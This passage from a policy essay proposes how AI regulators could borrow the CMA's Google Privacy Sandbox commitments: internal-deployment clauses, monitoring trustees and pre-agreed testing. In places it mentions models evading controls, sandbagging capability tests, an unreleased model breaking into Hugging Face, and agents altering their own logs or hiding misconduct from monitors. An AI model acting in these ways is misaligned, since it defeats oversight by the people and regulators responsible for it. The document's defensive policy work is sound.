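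A more practical comparison is between a developer's staff and its customers. If a developer withholds a model from customers until it passes certain tests, a regulator can ask why the developer's engineers are already using that model on the company's own systems. Sometimes the developer will have a good reason. For example, safety researchers may need a less restricted version to find the model's flaws. But the developer would have to explain the difference, and the regulator could check whether the explanation was true.

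### An illustration: a model for internal use

The illustrative clauses below adapt the Google text for an imaginary developer that is about to let its staff use a new model.

> 1. Purpose. These commitments are meant to prevent internal use of a Covered Model from (a) letting the model evade or disable the controls on it, (b) giving anyone dangerous help that the Developer would refuse a customer, or (c) helping to create new models faster than the Developer can test them.
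>
> 2. Criteria. Before Internal Deployment, the Developer will show the Regulator that:
>
> (a) its monitoring covers every task in which the model can run code or use passwords, and detected at least the agreed share of deliberate violations in an outside trial;
>
> (b) staff face the same restrictions as customers, apart from exceptions the Regulator has approved;
>
> (c) a named manager can stop all use of the model within the agreed time, and has done so in a drill; and
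>
> (d) it can complete the agreed safety tests on any new model that the Covered Model helps to build before staff start using that new model.
>
> The Developer may consider cost and usefulness only when choosing between plans that meet all four criteria.
>
> 3. Definitions. "Covered Model" means the model in the annex, any model derived from it, and any other model that matches or exceeds its results on the agreed capability tests. "Internal Deployment" begins when anyone outside the testing team, or any automated system, can use the model on the Developer's real code, data or networks.
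>
> 4. Circumvention. The Developer, its group companies and its contractors will not get around these commitments by any act or omission, including by renaming a model, changing a release date or describing ordinary use as research.

Unlike Google's criteria, these criteria have pass marks, and the developer cannot use its own costs to excuse a failure. The pass marks would go in an annex that the two sides could update together, and most of the bargaining would probably be about them.

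The developer could train the model for two more weeks and rename it. Google's wording about successors with "the same objective" worked because each advertising tool had a particular job. A general-purpose AI model does not, so the same wording could cover every model the company ever made. The illustration instead covers a new model if it derives from the old one or performs as well, so it covers the renamed model, which derives from the old one. A model trained from scratch could still fall outside the wording if it deliberately did badly on the tests, a possibility OpenAI allows for in its own tiers.

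On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If the obligations began at public release, a delay like this would postpone them too, even if staff were already using the model. The illustration avoids this problem because its obligations apply before internal use.

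However, if internal use itself slipped by three months and training continued, the developer's evidence would describe an older version of the model. The text needs another sentence requiring new evidence after any substantial further training.

The obligations remain the same if the developer decides to keep the model for internal use only. This would improve on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers internal deployment only "in some cases". Anthropic's risk reports go further, since they must include any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

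But the illustration would not have covered one of the most serious incidents of 2026. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under the illustration, Internal Deployment would not have begun, and the clause against circumvention would not have helped because there was no obligation that OpenAI could have circumvented.

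The developer would therefore need to commit separately to containing and monitoring models from the first training run in which they can use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and uses roughly 20% extra computing to do it, so a regulator could reasonably ask for this commitment.

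## Putting technical monitors inside the firm

Some of Google's promises concerned events that nobody outside the company could see. If an advertising engineer opened a file of Chrome browsing histories, the only trace might be a line in one of Google's own logs. Rivals would have no way of noticing, so they could not complain. During the negotiations, Google added a monitoring trustee to its offer to look for such traces. In *An update on our Privacy Sandbox commitments*, Google promised that the trustee would have "the access and technical expertise needed to ensure compliance".

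### A bank and a consultancy

Competition authorities often use monitoring trustees after mergers to check that a company sells the business it promised to sell. Google's trustee was the Dutch bank ING, which had a team for this kind of work. The CMA approved the appointment on 23 March 2022, almost six weeks after the commitments became binding.

Google chose and paid ING, but ING needed the CMA's continuing approval to stay in the job. The CMA (2022) set out ING's duties when it announced the appointment. ING had to report to the CMA in writing every quarter and tell it promptly of any reasonably suspected breach, whether deliberate, reckless or accidental. ING could also propose measures to Google and, with the CMA's approval, hire technical experts.

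ING's mandate covered only these parts of the commitments:

- the three limits on Google's use of personal data (paragraphs 25 to 27)
- the ban on self-preferencing, and the promise not to add restrictions on rival tracking technologies to Google's main advertising products (paragraphs 30 and 31)
- the promise not to circumvent any of those obligations (paragraph 33).

The CMA itself oversaw the testing, the consultation and the design of the tools. ING could check whether a design favoured Google, but the CMA (2023) explained that ING did not judge designs against the five criteria, which included privacy and publishers' revenue. The CMA was responsible for weighing those criteria against each other.

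The work needed people who understood data systems and advertising auctions. Before Google appointed ING, the CMA told Google what technical skills it expected, and a trustee would clearly have to hire a specialist firm to supply them. ING drew up a shortlist and interviewed several of the companies jointly with CMA officials. They also required conflict-of-interest checks at the start and throughout the work.

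On 26 September 2022 the CMA approved S-RM, a UK-based consultancy. Its team included data scientists and people who had worked in digital advertising, according to the CMA's October update (2022). S-RM analysed how data moved through Google's systems and who could access it. ING coordinated this work and remained responsible for advising the CMA.

By then the commitments had been in force for seven and a half months, and ING had delivered two quarterly reports without a technical expert.

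### What the monitors examined

An annex to Google's commitments lists what ING's quarterly statement had to cover. ING reviewed logs of access to any dataset relevant to the data limits. ING had to list every time advertising systems or staff had accessed one, with the justification. Google also had to describe the technical barriers that kept this data away from its advertising systems.

The commitments made a deliberate exception to those barriers by letting Google keep using the data to fight spam and fraud. A team could in principle obtain data for fraud prevention and then use it to target advertisements, so the annex required an explanation of how Google limited such access to its stated purpose.

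To check compliance with the ban on self-preferencing, ING reviewed Google's records of key design decisions and of how Google had applied the five criteria to them. It also checked how Google carried out its guidelines on contact between Chrome and advertising staff. These guidelines mattered because a Chrome engineer could help Google's advertising business without sharing any data, for example by telling a colleague about a planned change months before rivals heard of it.

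Google also kept documents that other companies had labelled confidential in a secure store that its advertising staff could not open. ING checked how this worked in practice, and reviewed staff training and any internal reports of misconduct.

The CMA also received everything Google gave ING for these statements, so officials did not have to rely on ING's summary. The CMA could demand any other information it needed to monitor the commitments.

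### What the update reports recorded

ING's first report, which covered the period to 16 May 2022, raised no reportable concerns. Much of the early work went into creating evidence for later reports. In its July update, the CMA (2022) reported that, because of the commitments, Google had begun to produce and keep access logs for the relevant systems, set up a more formal process for Privacy Sandbox decisions, and added protections for advertisers' data.

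By October 2022 ING had tested how the internal working groups that designed the Privacy Sandbox were organised and dealt with each other. More than 90% of the staff in those groups had completed formal training on the commitments, including everyone who dealt regularly with outside partners or represented Google at W3C, the web's main standards body. ING also had Google put more detail into its decision records so that reviewers could challenge particular decisions.

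S-RM then began reviewing the technical arguments behind some key decisions and assessing which people and groups had access to what. The CMA's testing team started talking to S-RM directly, and said this helped where questions of design and compliance overlapped. For example, an advertising company's complaint about how a tool worked could also be evidence that the tool favoured Google.

The hardest technical job was finding out where data went. Restricting access to a database achieves little if a copy sits elsewhere in the company. In April 2023 the CMA (2023) reported that the monitors were developing plans to investigate data flows, including possible use of data from secondary storage. The CMA's *Q3 2023 update report* (2023) said they were still developing those plans, as did the CMA (2024) in January 2024. In April 2024 the CMA (2024) mentioned detailed work on anti-abuse systems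 and on uses of Google Analytics data, but gave no results from tracing copies.

The data limits would begin only when Google removed third-party cookies, then due in the second half of 2024, which made this pace less alarming. The CMA wanted the controls in operation well before that date. Even so, two years after the commitments began, the monitors were still learning how Google controlled its data.

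The January 2024 update also recorded some companies' suspicion that Chrome was still making changes at the request of Google's advertising business, although Google had agreed not to make major design changes during the main tests. The CMA replied that preferential access would be a breach, that it had seen no direct evidence of it, and that it had raised the matter with Google. The monitors were well placed to investigate this suspicion. An outsider could not have settled it without reading any requests that advertising staff sent to Chrome.

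Monitoring lost much of its purpose in July 2024, when Google abandoned its plan to remove the cookies. The CMA (2024) covered monitoring in a single footnote that November, reporting no breaches from April to September. ING reported none for the last quarter of 2024 either. The CMA released Google from the commitments in October 2025, though some companies wanted to keep them in case Google changed its mind. The CMA decided that the burden of compliance and monitoring would be disproportionate, according to Clifford Chance's *UK competition authority releases Google Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2025).

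### What a clean record can prove

The CMA repeatedly reported in its updates that the trustee "has not informed the CMA of any instances of Google being non-compliant". This is good evidence that Google did the things ING could see directly, such as training its staff, recording decisions and writing rules on internal contact. The monitors came back every quarter, and Google's staff knew that outsiders would read their records, which may have prevented some breaches. ING could also propose corrections before a weakness became a breach, so a count of breaches probably understates what the monitors changed.

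The record provides no evidence that Google obeyed the data limits, because they never took effect. In a summary table in its early updates, the CMA marked Google "compliant" on its use of data. The CMA explained in the first update that some obligations had not yet begun, but a reader who looked only at the table could have concluded that Google was already keeping to the limits.

The evidence on self-preferencing lies somewhere in between. Decision records show the reasons staff wrote down, and anyone who wanted to help Google's advertising business would be unlikely to write that down. Access logs miss data shared in conversation or copied to systems that keep no logs. Outsiders could not judge how well the monitors dealt with these problems, because much of ING's work was confidential, especially its investigations of Google's internal systems.

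A clean report is stronger evidence of compliance when the monitor was more likely to catch a breach. Suppose a breach continues for three years and the monitor has a 10% chance of noticing it each quarter. If those chances are independent, the monitor has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of noticing it within the twelve quarters. But if the breach leaves no trace in anything the monitor can open, the chance is zero, and twelve clean reports are no better evidence than one.

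The CMA's updates describe what the monitors did, but not how likely they were to catch a breach. A future monitor could measure this. With a senior manager's permission, a few employees could break the access rules on purpose, and the monitor could count how many of those violations its reviewers found.

### Microsoft's technical committee

The best-known precedent comes from the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft over its Windows monopoly. The court's 2002 judgment created a technical committee of three experts to help check that Microsoft complied. Microsoft chose one member, the governments that had sued it chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all three and their staff.

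The committee's access went further than ING's published mandate. It had an office on Microsoft's premises and could interview employees, read source code and test products (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*). By 2006 it had about 40 people. They tested Windows Vista before its release, when Microsoft could still fix problems without changing software on customers' computers.

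The committee's longest job concerned communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange information with servers. Microsoft had to license these so that rivals could build servers that worked well with Windows, but the documentation it supplied was incomplete and often wrong. The judgment did not define good documentation. The committee's engineers tried to build working software from what Microsoft supplied and recorded the errors they found, which gave Microsoft a list of errors to fix and the court a way to measure progress.

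In 2006, more than three years after the judgment, Microsoft agreed to rewrite much of the documentation. The court extended parts of the judgment past its original expiry date of November 2007, largely because of the documentation. The judgment ended in May 2011, so the committee's work lasted about eight years.

Arnao and colleagues consider the Microsoft committee a success and want the new committee at Google to copy it. Contributors to their report include employees of DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company. Both companies stand to gain from strict supervision of Google. The Microsoft committee improved the documentation and resolved technical disputes. It is less clear whether the judgment did much for competition, since Windows still ran on most personal computers when the judgment ended.

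### The French fine

A French case shows what can happen when a company does not cooperate with its monitor. In June 2022 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, accepted commitments from Google about paying news publishers and agencies for their content. Google had to negotiate in good faith and give publishers the information they needed to judge its offers. A monitoring trustee checked whether Google complied.

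In March 2024 the authority fined Google €250 million after finding that it had broken four of its seven commitments and had failed to cooperate with the trustee. The authority also found that Google had used publishers' content to train the AI model behind its chatbot Bard (later renamed Gemini) without telling the publishers or the authority. Google agreed not to contest the facts.

For almost two years, trustees monitored Google in both countries, and it had a clean record in the UK but serious breaches in France. This difference does not show that ING, the UK trustee, was careless. The French obligations applied from the start, and publishers knew when Google had withheld information from them. In the UK, the data limits had not yet begun, and rivals could not see Chrome's design process.

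The French authority could also fine Google directly for breaking its commitments, which the CMA could not do. The UK commitments required Google to appoint ING and instruct it to report, but contained no separate promise to answer ING's questions. An AI regulator should make answering the monitor's questions an explicit obligation, backed by a fine, because a developer could otherwise make the monitor's work useless by responding slowly.

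### The committee for Google's search business

The newest such monitor is the technical committee in the US case over Google's search monopoly. The December 2025 judgment requires Google to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. The committee's five experts will help decide who qualifies, check that the data is useful and secure, and investigate complaints.

The judgment gives the committee access to Google's source code, algorithms, data, staff, systems and premises. Google must pay for whatever staff and consultants are "reasonably necessary", subject to the approval of the governments that sued it. The committee reports to those governments every three months for three years and every six months after that. Its members and staff may not speak publicly about its work.

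The court appointed the first three committee members on 21 January 2026, according to a status report by the Justice Department (2026) and the states. The Justice Department had picked Tammy Savage, who chairs the committee, the states Gerry Campbell, and Google John Abowd, a professor. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that these three then selected Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, and that the judge approved both.

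Arguments over the committee's own terms have taken up much of its first year. Google wanted the posts to be part-time, with pay closer to that of expert witnesses, according to PYMNTS. The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report* (2026) describes how the two sides disagreed in May over how much Google could see of what other companies told the committee. May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that on 23 June the judge said Google deserved more information about the committee, though he worried about a "battle royale".

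In July the government side proposed that nobody should be able to force the committee's staff to testify, and Google sent back edits, according to a later Justice Department *Joint Status Report* (2026). In mid-August the parties were still discussing who would cover the staff's legal costs if someone sued them, and what jobs people could take after leaving (Justice Department, 2026). Both sides have also appealed. Google asked the court to suspend part of the remedies in the meantime, but did not ask it to stop the preparations. Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* described the request as undecided when the first members were starting work.

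None of these arguments is unreasonable. A company should know who can read its source code, and an engineer should know whether she can be sued for her work. But the arguments took up most of a year after the judgment, and an AI developer could release several models in that time. A regulator should therefore settle standard terms for monitors before it needs one.

### Five choices for a regulator

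| | ING and S-RM at Google | Microsoft committee | Google search committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | Google chose ING and ING chose S-RM, both with CMA approval | One member each for Microsoft and the governments; those two chose a third | One each for Google, the Justice Department and the states; those three chose two more |
| Who pays | Google | Microsoft | Google |
| What it may open | Access logs, decision records, descriptions of data controls | Source code, staff, unreleased products | Source code, algorithms, data, staff, systems, premises |
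| Whom it tells | CMA | The governments and the court | The governments and the court |
| How long it stays | Up to six years; ended after about three and a half | About eight years | Until the judgment expires |

Letting the company choose the monitor is quick, and the company is more likely to trust someone it picked. However, a monitor that hopes for more such work has a reason to avoid seeming difficult. The CMA reduced this problem by approving ING and helping to interview candidates for the technical job. Panels with members from each side avoid depending on one choice, but the members can continue the original dispute. For AI, the regulator could choose from a list of firms it has vetted and let the developer object only over a conflict of interest or a security risk.

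The company paid in all three cases, which spares taxpayers the cost. Control over the budget matters more. If a monitor has to ask the company for money for each investigation, the company can delay the work by questioning the bill. Arnao and colleagues recommend a predictable annual budget for the Google search committee. An AI regulator could collect the money from developers and pay the monitor directly.

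Limiting a monitor to a list of documents makes its job clear, but also lets the company know which records nobody will check. A broad right to inspect anything relevant is safer, provided that someone records how the monitor uses it. Even a broad right is useless if the records do not exist. Arnao and colleagues warn that large technology companies often respond to awkward requests by saying that they "do not keep this data". The obligations should therefore specify which records the company must create and how long it must keep them. Under the UK commitments, Google was expected to record how it assessed key design decisions, but the commitments did not specify how long it had to keep those records.

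A monitor needs to be free to warn the regulator without the company's prior agreement, and to protect people who talk to it. Google's rivals might keep quiet if Google could read their complaints, and an AI developer's own engineers would have even more to lose. But the company needs enough detail to answer an accusation. Arnao and colleagues suggest allowing anonymous complaints and, where possible, asking complainants before sharing anything with Google.

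Confidentiality has a drawback too, because the public cannot tell a thorough monitor from a lazy one. The regulator could publish what the monitor examined, what it could not examine and how many problems the company fixed, without revealing secrets. The CMA's updates included some of this information.

ING's job depended on commitments about one planned change, so it made sense for the job to end with the plan. An AI developer keeps training new models and using them internally, so its monitor should stay as long as the company has models that meet the regulator's threshold. The monitor's staff may need to rotate, because people who spend years inside a company can start to adopt its point of view.

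### What a monitor would open at an AI developer

Most of the evidence that ING and the Microsoft committee used has a close counterpart at a frontier AI developer:

| Evidence at Google or Microsoft | Counterpart at an AI developer | What a monitor could check | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of design decisions | Decisions to start, continue or change a training run, or to let staff use a model | Whether managers had seen bad test results when they went ahead | The records reveal valuable training methods |
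| Google's assessments of its designs against the criteria | Evaluation records, including failed and abandoned tests | Whether the developer reported all the results or only the good ones | They may contain dangerous instructions or unknown software flaws |
| Logs of who opened data | Logs of which staff and AI agents used a model, and for what | Whether internal use began early or went beyond the approved tasks | There is far too much to read, and some of it is private |
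| Barriers around advertising data | Barriers around unreleased models, and between test questions and training data | Whether a model could reach the internet or had seen its test in advance | A description of the barriers would help an attacker |
| Rules on contact between Chrome and advertising staff | Rules on contact between those who train models and those who test them | Whether trainers knew what the tests would ask | Small teams may need to do both jobs |
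| Source code and unreleased Windows | Access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards removed | Whether the monitor gets the same results as the developer | Misuse of the model, or theft of its weights |

A monitor can learn a lot by comparing these records. Suppose a developer has promised that its engineers will not use a new model until certain safety tests are complete. The decision record shows when a manager approved internal use, the evaluation records show when each test finished, and the usage logs show when an engineer first gave the model a task. If an engineer used the model on Tuesday and the last test finished that Friday, the developer appears to have broken its promise. The monitor can discover this without running the model or knowing how the company trained it.

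The comparison works only if the developer keeps the logs where the model cannot change them. Google's monitors had to worry only about tampering by people, but an AI agent with broad permissions could delete or alter the record of its actions, either because someone told it to or because doing so helped it finish a task. A separate system should therefore write the logs, and neither the agents nor the engineers who run them should have permission to edit what it writes.

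If thousands of agents work around the clock, they will also produce more logs than any team of monitors can read. The monitors could read a random sample and every case involving passwords, production systems or an attempt to get outside a test environment. They could use AI to search the rest, preferably a different model from the one under investigation, which might miss or hide its own misconduct.

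Training decisions raise the hardest questions of trade secrecy. A training method may be simple enough to remember, and could save a competitor months of work. Google's advertising data was also valuable, but a consultant could not have memorised it. The US search judgment bars committee members from working for Google or its competitors while they serve and for one year afterwards, unless the court agrees. A year might be long enough for many AI secrets to lose their value, but the restriction would make the job harder to fill. The monitor also rarely needs the full method. To check whether a manager ignored a warning, it needs the warning, the reply and the date. The developer could black out the technical details unless they mattered to the decision.

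Evaluation records need protection for a different reason. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce instructions that should stay on the developer's premises. A cybersecurity test may uncover unfixed flaws. A few monitors with security clearance could read this material on site and send the regulator their conclusions without the dangerous details. ING's arrangement, under which the CMA received everything that Google gave ING for its reports, would be a bad idea here because each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

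Giving monitors access to the model itself is the greatest security risk. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. A monitor would learn much less from reading them than the Microsoft committee learned from reading source code, because even the developer cannot tell how a model will behave just by reading its weights. Monitors therefore have little reason to hold a copy. They could instead send questions to the model on the developer's computers, and the developer could log their use as it logs its engineers'.

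Monitors would sometimes need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, to find out what a user could do after getting around them. The developer's safety staff already use such versions, and monitors should work under the same limits, such as a closed test environment and a second person to approve dangerous experiments. If the developer refuses access even under these limits, monitors can still check dates, approvals and logs, but they have to take the developer's word for what the model can do.

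## Designing tests that the regulator can trust

The CMA could learn from Google's records how the company had made a decision, but not how much a newspaper would earn without third-party cookies. Finding that out required switching the cookies off in real browsers and measuring the revenue. Only Google could do this across Chrome, and it stood to gain from a good result. The commitments therefore gave the CMA a say in the tests before Google ran them.

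### The testing clause

Google promised to seek the CMA's agreement on the design of every significant test of how well the new tools worked, including each test's data and benchmarks. It had to test the tools separately and then together before it could begin the waiting period before removing the cookies.

If the CMA and Google disagreed about a test's design, the CMA could send Google the design it preferred, and Google had 20 working days to agree. If Google refused, the CMA could use its powers under section 31B, including reopening the case.

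Google also had to give the CMA the results and explain the data and analysis behind them. It had to publish the results with enough detail about its methods for publishers, advertisers and ad tech firms to judge what they meant for their own businesses. It could leave its code and business secrets out of the published version, but might still have to show them to the CMA.

Google could still run other tests of its own design, as long as it told the CMA in advance and discussed with it whether to publish the results. This was a sensible precaution, because a company that runs ten tests and publishes only the most favourable result can mislead people without falsifying anything.

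### Why other companies had to test too

In November 2022, more than a year before the main tests, the CMA published its proposed designs and asked for comments. The CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2022) said experiments would cover the effects on publishers, advertisers and competition, but not on privacy or users' experience.

It also explained why tests by Google alone would not be enough. The price of an advertisement depends on everyone who bids for it, so a test in which only Google used the new tools would have measured an auction with many bidders missing. Google's platforms also handled only part of the market, and the results might differ elsewhere.

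The same document listed the experiment's likely weaknesses: some companies would not take part, others would commit only a fraction of their budgets, and all participants would still be learning to use the tools. The CMA listed these before anyone had results, so critics could not credibly accuse it of inventing them to discount a result it disliked.

Companies replied that testing was expensive and that they needed more practical detail. In guidance published under the same title in June 2023, the CMA gave them standard tables for their results and 13 questions to answer, including how long each test had lasted, which customers it covered and how the company had measured uncertainty. In additional guidance in October 2023, the CMA told ad tech firms not to let advertisers choose whether to take part in a particular group. Otherwise, the advertisers that relied most on cookies could have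 avoided the group without cookies.

### Four groups of browsers

Chrome randomly assigned browsers representing about 10% of its traffic to these groups:

| Group | Share of traffic | Third-party cookies | New tools | What it represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 1% | On | On, but companies were asked to bid without them | The situation at the time |
| Label-only treatment | 7.5% | On, but testers were meant to ignore them | On | A rehearsal of Google's plan |
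| Control 2 | 0.25% | Off | Off | Removing cookies with no replacement |
| Cookieless treatment | 0.75% | Off | On | Google's plan |

Each browser sent advertising companies a label identifying its group. The label-only group was available from November 2023, and Chrome began switching cookies off for the test in January 2024. Google (2023) told publishers that its own test would compare Control 1, Control 2 and the cookieless treatment, "as recommended by the CMA". Larger groups would have given more precise results, but Google worried about breaking websites and costing them money.

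The CMA gave more weight to tests on the cookieless group, where Chrome had blocked the cookie and no bidder could get it from the browser. In the label-only group, a company taking part in the test might ignore a reader's cookie while a company outside the test used it to outbid everyone else.

Most of these were A/B tests, which compare two similar groups that differ in one respect. If publishers earned less from cookieless browsers than from Control 1 browsers, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference, losing cookies was probably the reason.

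An A/A test measures the same events twice. Companies could use one to check Attribution Reporting, the tool for counting sales, because Control 1 browsers had both that tool and cookies. Suppose cookies recorded 100 sales and Attribution Reporting recorded 70 of them. The missing 30 would be the tool's error, since both methods measured the same people and advertisements. The CMA found no significant problems with this method. The method could not work for Topics or Protected Audience, because those tools affect who wins an auction and a publisher cannot sell the same space twice.

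### What the tests found

Google and 24 other businesses sent in reports. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) concluded that publishers earned about 30% less per impression (one showing of one advertisement) without cookies, even with the new tools.

The 30% figure is the median of ten comparable results from testers other than Google. All ten showed a fall, ranging from about 20% to 50%. Google's own results were at or below the low end of that range.

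| Change from Control 1, with the new tools on | Google's result | Other testers' results |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher revenue per impression | −27% on Ad Manager, −15% on AdSense | Median −30% |
| Total publisher revenue | −21% on Ad Manager, −18% on AdSense | −43%, −58%, −74% |
| Advertisers' spending | −14% on Display & Video 360, −11% on Google Ads | −42%, −60%, −67% |
| Share of advertisements clicked | +4% on Display & Video 360 | −12%, −24%, −30%, −67% |

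Ad Manager and AdSense are Google's services for publishers, while Display & Video 360 and Google Ads are its services for buying advertisements.

The results for buyers varied so much that the CMA did not try to summarise them in one number. They varied partly because the companies did different work. Some specialised in remarketing, which means showing people products they have already looked at and depends heavily on cookies. When Google looked only at remarketing on Display & Video 360, it found that spending fell by about half, which was much closer to the other testers' results.

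The CMA gave little weight to the impression prices that testers reported, because some testers' methods could have affected them. Three companies reported price changes of −14%, −65% and +225%. Some testers had deliberately spent the same amount in each group, which would push up the price of each impression in the cookieless group because there were fewer to buy.

Protected Audience recovered some of the lost value, but buyers who added Topics to it found that this helped very little. Attribution Reporting was often inaccurate. Google considered an error of more than 20% in a campaign's sales count to be very high. On two of its three products for advertising on other companies' sites, more than two thirds of campaigns that counted sales after a click had errors that large. On Google's own sites, the figures were 15% for Search and 25% for YouTube.

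The tests provided useful evidence about the CMA's original concern that Google would lose less than its rivals. Search would have lost less than 10% of its revenue, but YouTube would have lost between 10% and 20%, about as much as some of Google's advertising competitors. The tests therefore supported the concern more strongly for Search than for Google's business as a whole.

### How much the new tools recovered

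A fall in revenue does not show how useful the new tools were, because revenue might have fallen much further without them. Control 2 makes it possible to work this out:

> share recovered = (treatment − Control 2) / (Control 1 − Control 2)

Google (2024) published the figures for automated advertising sales through Ad Manager. Compared with Control 1, publishers' revenue was 34% lower in Control 2 and 20% lower in the cookieless treatment group. If Control 1 earned £100, Control 2 earned £66 and the treatment group earned £80:

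> (80 − 66) / (100 − 66) = 14 / 34 ≈ 41%

Losing cookies cost publishers £34, and the new tools recovered £14 of that. Google put the improvement at 13 percentage points rather than 14 because of rounding, which would mean the tools recovered 38% of the loss.

The tools recovered much less of the loss when it is measured by revenue per impression. The CMA calculated that they recovered only about 11% on Ad Manager. The measures differ because Ad Manager sold about 8% more impressions in the treatment group than in Control 1. Each impression earned 27% less, so total revenue was 0.73 × 1.08, or about 79% of the Control 1 level.

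Google may have taken those extra impressions from rival platforms that were not yet ready to use the tools. If so, part of the 41% was a gain for Google rather than for publishers. The CMA thought the pattern was consistent with this explanation but gave it little weight because so few other companies were testing at the time.

Google also used "recovery" in a more flattering sense. Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reported an 86% recovery in advertisers' spending on Display & Video 360, meaning that spending was at 86% of its level with cookies. But advertisers would still have spent something without the tools, so the tools did not account for all of the 86%. Using the formula above, the CMA put the share recovered at around 50%.

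Both numbers are accurate, but a busy reader could easily confuse them. A regulator should therefore agree on the definition of success, as well as the experiment, before anyone has results.

Publication at least let outsiders check such claims. *Independence for Whom and from Whom* (Koran, 2025), an article for the ad tech industry body Prebid, used the CMA's summary to emphasise double-digit losses and slower web pages. Prebid's members had an interest in keeping cookies, and Google had an interest in its tools looking good, but readers could check both accounts against the same figures.

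The CMA's summary also probably contains an error. It says that the tools improved Ad Manager's revenue per impression by 13 percentage points, which is inconsistent with the published recovery of 11%. The 13 points appear to be Google's figure for total revenue.

### What could have distorted the results

Companies had to invest in the new tools before they could trade in the cookieless group, and many had not done so. With fewer bidders, prices there were probably lower than they would have been with full adoption. This distorted Google's results most, because Google tested between January and March 2024, before most other companies had started.

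Low adoption also limited what the tools could do. Attribution Reporting, for example, could count a sale only if the advertiser, the publisher and the firms between them had all set it up. Academics working with an ad tech firm found that low adoption among sellers was a main reason for the poor recovery.

Some selling platforms also did not pass on the browsers' labels, so buyers could not identify all the traffic in the experiment. They missed more of Control 1 than of the treatment group, which made the new tools look better than they were. Criteo, an advertising company that specialises in remarketing, estimated that this bias could inflate publishers' apparent revenue in the treatment group by around 50%.

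Criteo had a commercial interest in keeping cookies, and correcting this error made Google's tools look worse. But it had run one of the largest tests. *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements* describes eight weeks of testing with most of Criteo's 18,000 advertisers and 1,200 publishers, at more than 100 million impressions a week. The academics also found a way around the missing labels, and the CMA relied on both sets of results.

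Information from cookies also contaminated the groups that were supposed to do without it. Some sellers recognised readers in other ways and put an identifier back into the auction. Bidding software had been trained on years of cookie data and could still use what it had learned after the cookie was gone. Both problems generally made the difference between the groups look smaller.

Displacement probably made the difference look bigger. An advertiser who got poor results from cookieless browsers could move the money to the other 99% of Chrome's traffic, which would have been impossible if Google had removed cookies everywhere. Some testers tried to prevent this by keeping spending equal across the groups, but that could hide changes the CMA wanted to see, such as advertisers moving to Search or YouTube. The CMA accepted results from testers whether or not they made this adjustment.

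Finally, every company could see which browsers were in which group, and the CMA knew that this might change how companies behaved. A company that wanted to keep cookies could have bid carelessly in the cookieless group to make Google's tools look bad. Hiding the labels would not have helped much, because a missing cookie was a strong clue. The CMA saw no clear sign of such behaviour, although most testers did not supply the data needed to rule it out.

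Some of these errors raised the results and others lowered them, and the CMA could not always tell which. Google was also still improving the tools, and companies were still learning to use them. The CMA therefore called the results a "snapshot" of the period from late 2023 to mid-2024, rather than a forecast. By the time it published them in June 2025, Google had abandoned its plan, and the CMA used them mainly to judge how much the tools still mattered when it considered releasing Google from the commitments.

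### What a regulator of frontier models could copy

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which relies on developers' agreement for access, might not get the two companies' latest models. AISI was still publishing findings from pre-release tests in December. Even so, a regulator needs developers to be under a duty like Google's, so that they cannot avoid an awkward test by declining to take part.

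The most useful part of the Google clause to copy is agreeing on the test in advance. A developer and a regulator could settle which tasks a model will attempt, what tools it will have, how many attempts it will get and what result would count as dangerous. If they left these choices until after the test, the developer could blame a bad result on an unrealistic task, and the regulator could change the threshold.

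Twenty working days is a long time to argue about a model that is ready for use, so the regulator should agree on standard test designs before any particular model exists and leave only the details for later. It should also require notice of every safety test, as the CMA did for Google's alternative tests, so that a developer cannot publish only its good results.

Independent testers are valuable for AI too, but they would have to be different organisations from those that tested Google's changes. Google's rivals made good testers because they had their own customers and data. A rival AI developer would have the skills to test a competitor's model, but it could learn the competitor's secrets. Government institutes and specialist non-profits are better suited. They could all answer a standard set of questions like the CMA's, including which version of the model they tested, what safeguards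 were in place, and how much time and money they spent.

Full publication would be harder, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its next model on them, and some questions would also help criminals. Google's clause offers a compromise because it separated what the public could see from what the CMA could see. An AI regulator could publish the method and overall results while keeping the questions and the model's dangerous answers confidential.

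### Why a catastrophe cannot have a control group

Google could switch cookies off for 1% of browsers because the likely harm was small and reversible. Some websites would stop working properly and some publishers would earn less for a few months. No regulator could give a dangerous model to 1% of the public and wait to see whether anyone built a weapon with it. The harm would also spread beyond the treatment group, since a pandemic would reach people who had never used the model.

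Rare events are difficult to measure even without this ethical problem. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and it never does anything catastrophic. If the true rate of catastrophes were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than that. But if customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 300 catastrophes a day.

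Control groups can still help with smaller questions. For example, researchers could ask one group of volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure using the model, and another to plan it using ordinary web searches. The difference would indicate how much practical help the model gives, but not how many people want to make a weapon or how much more a determined expert could achieve.

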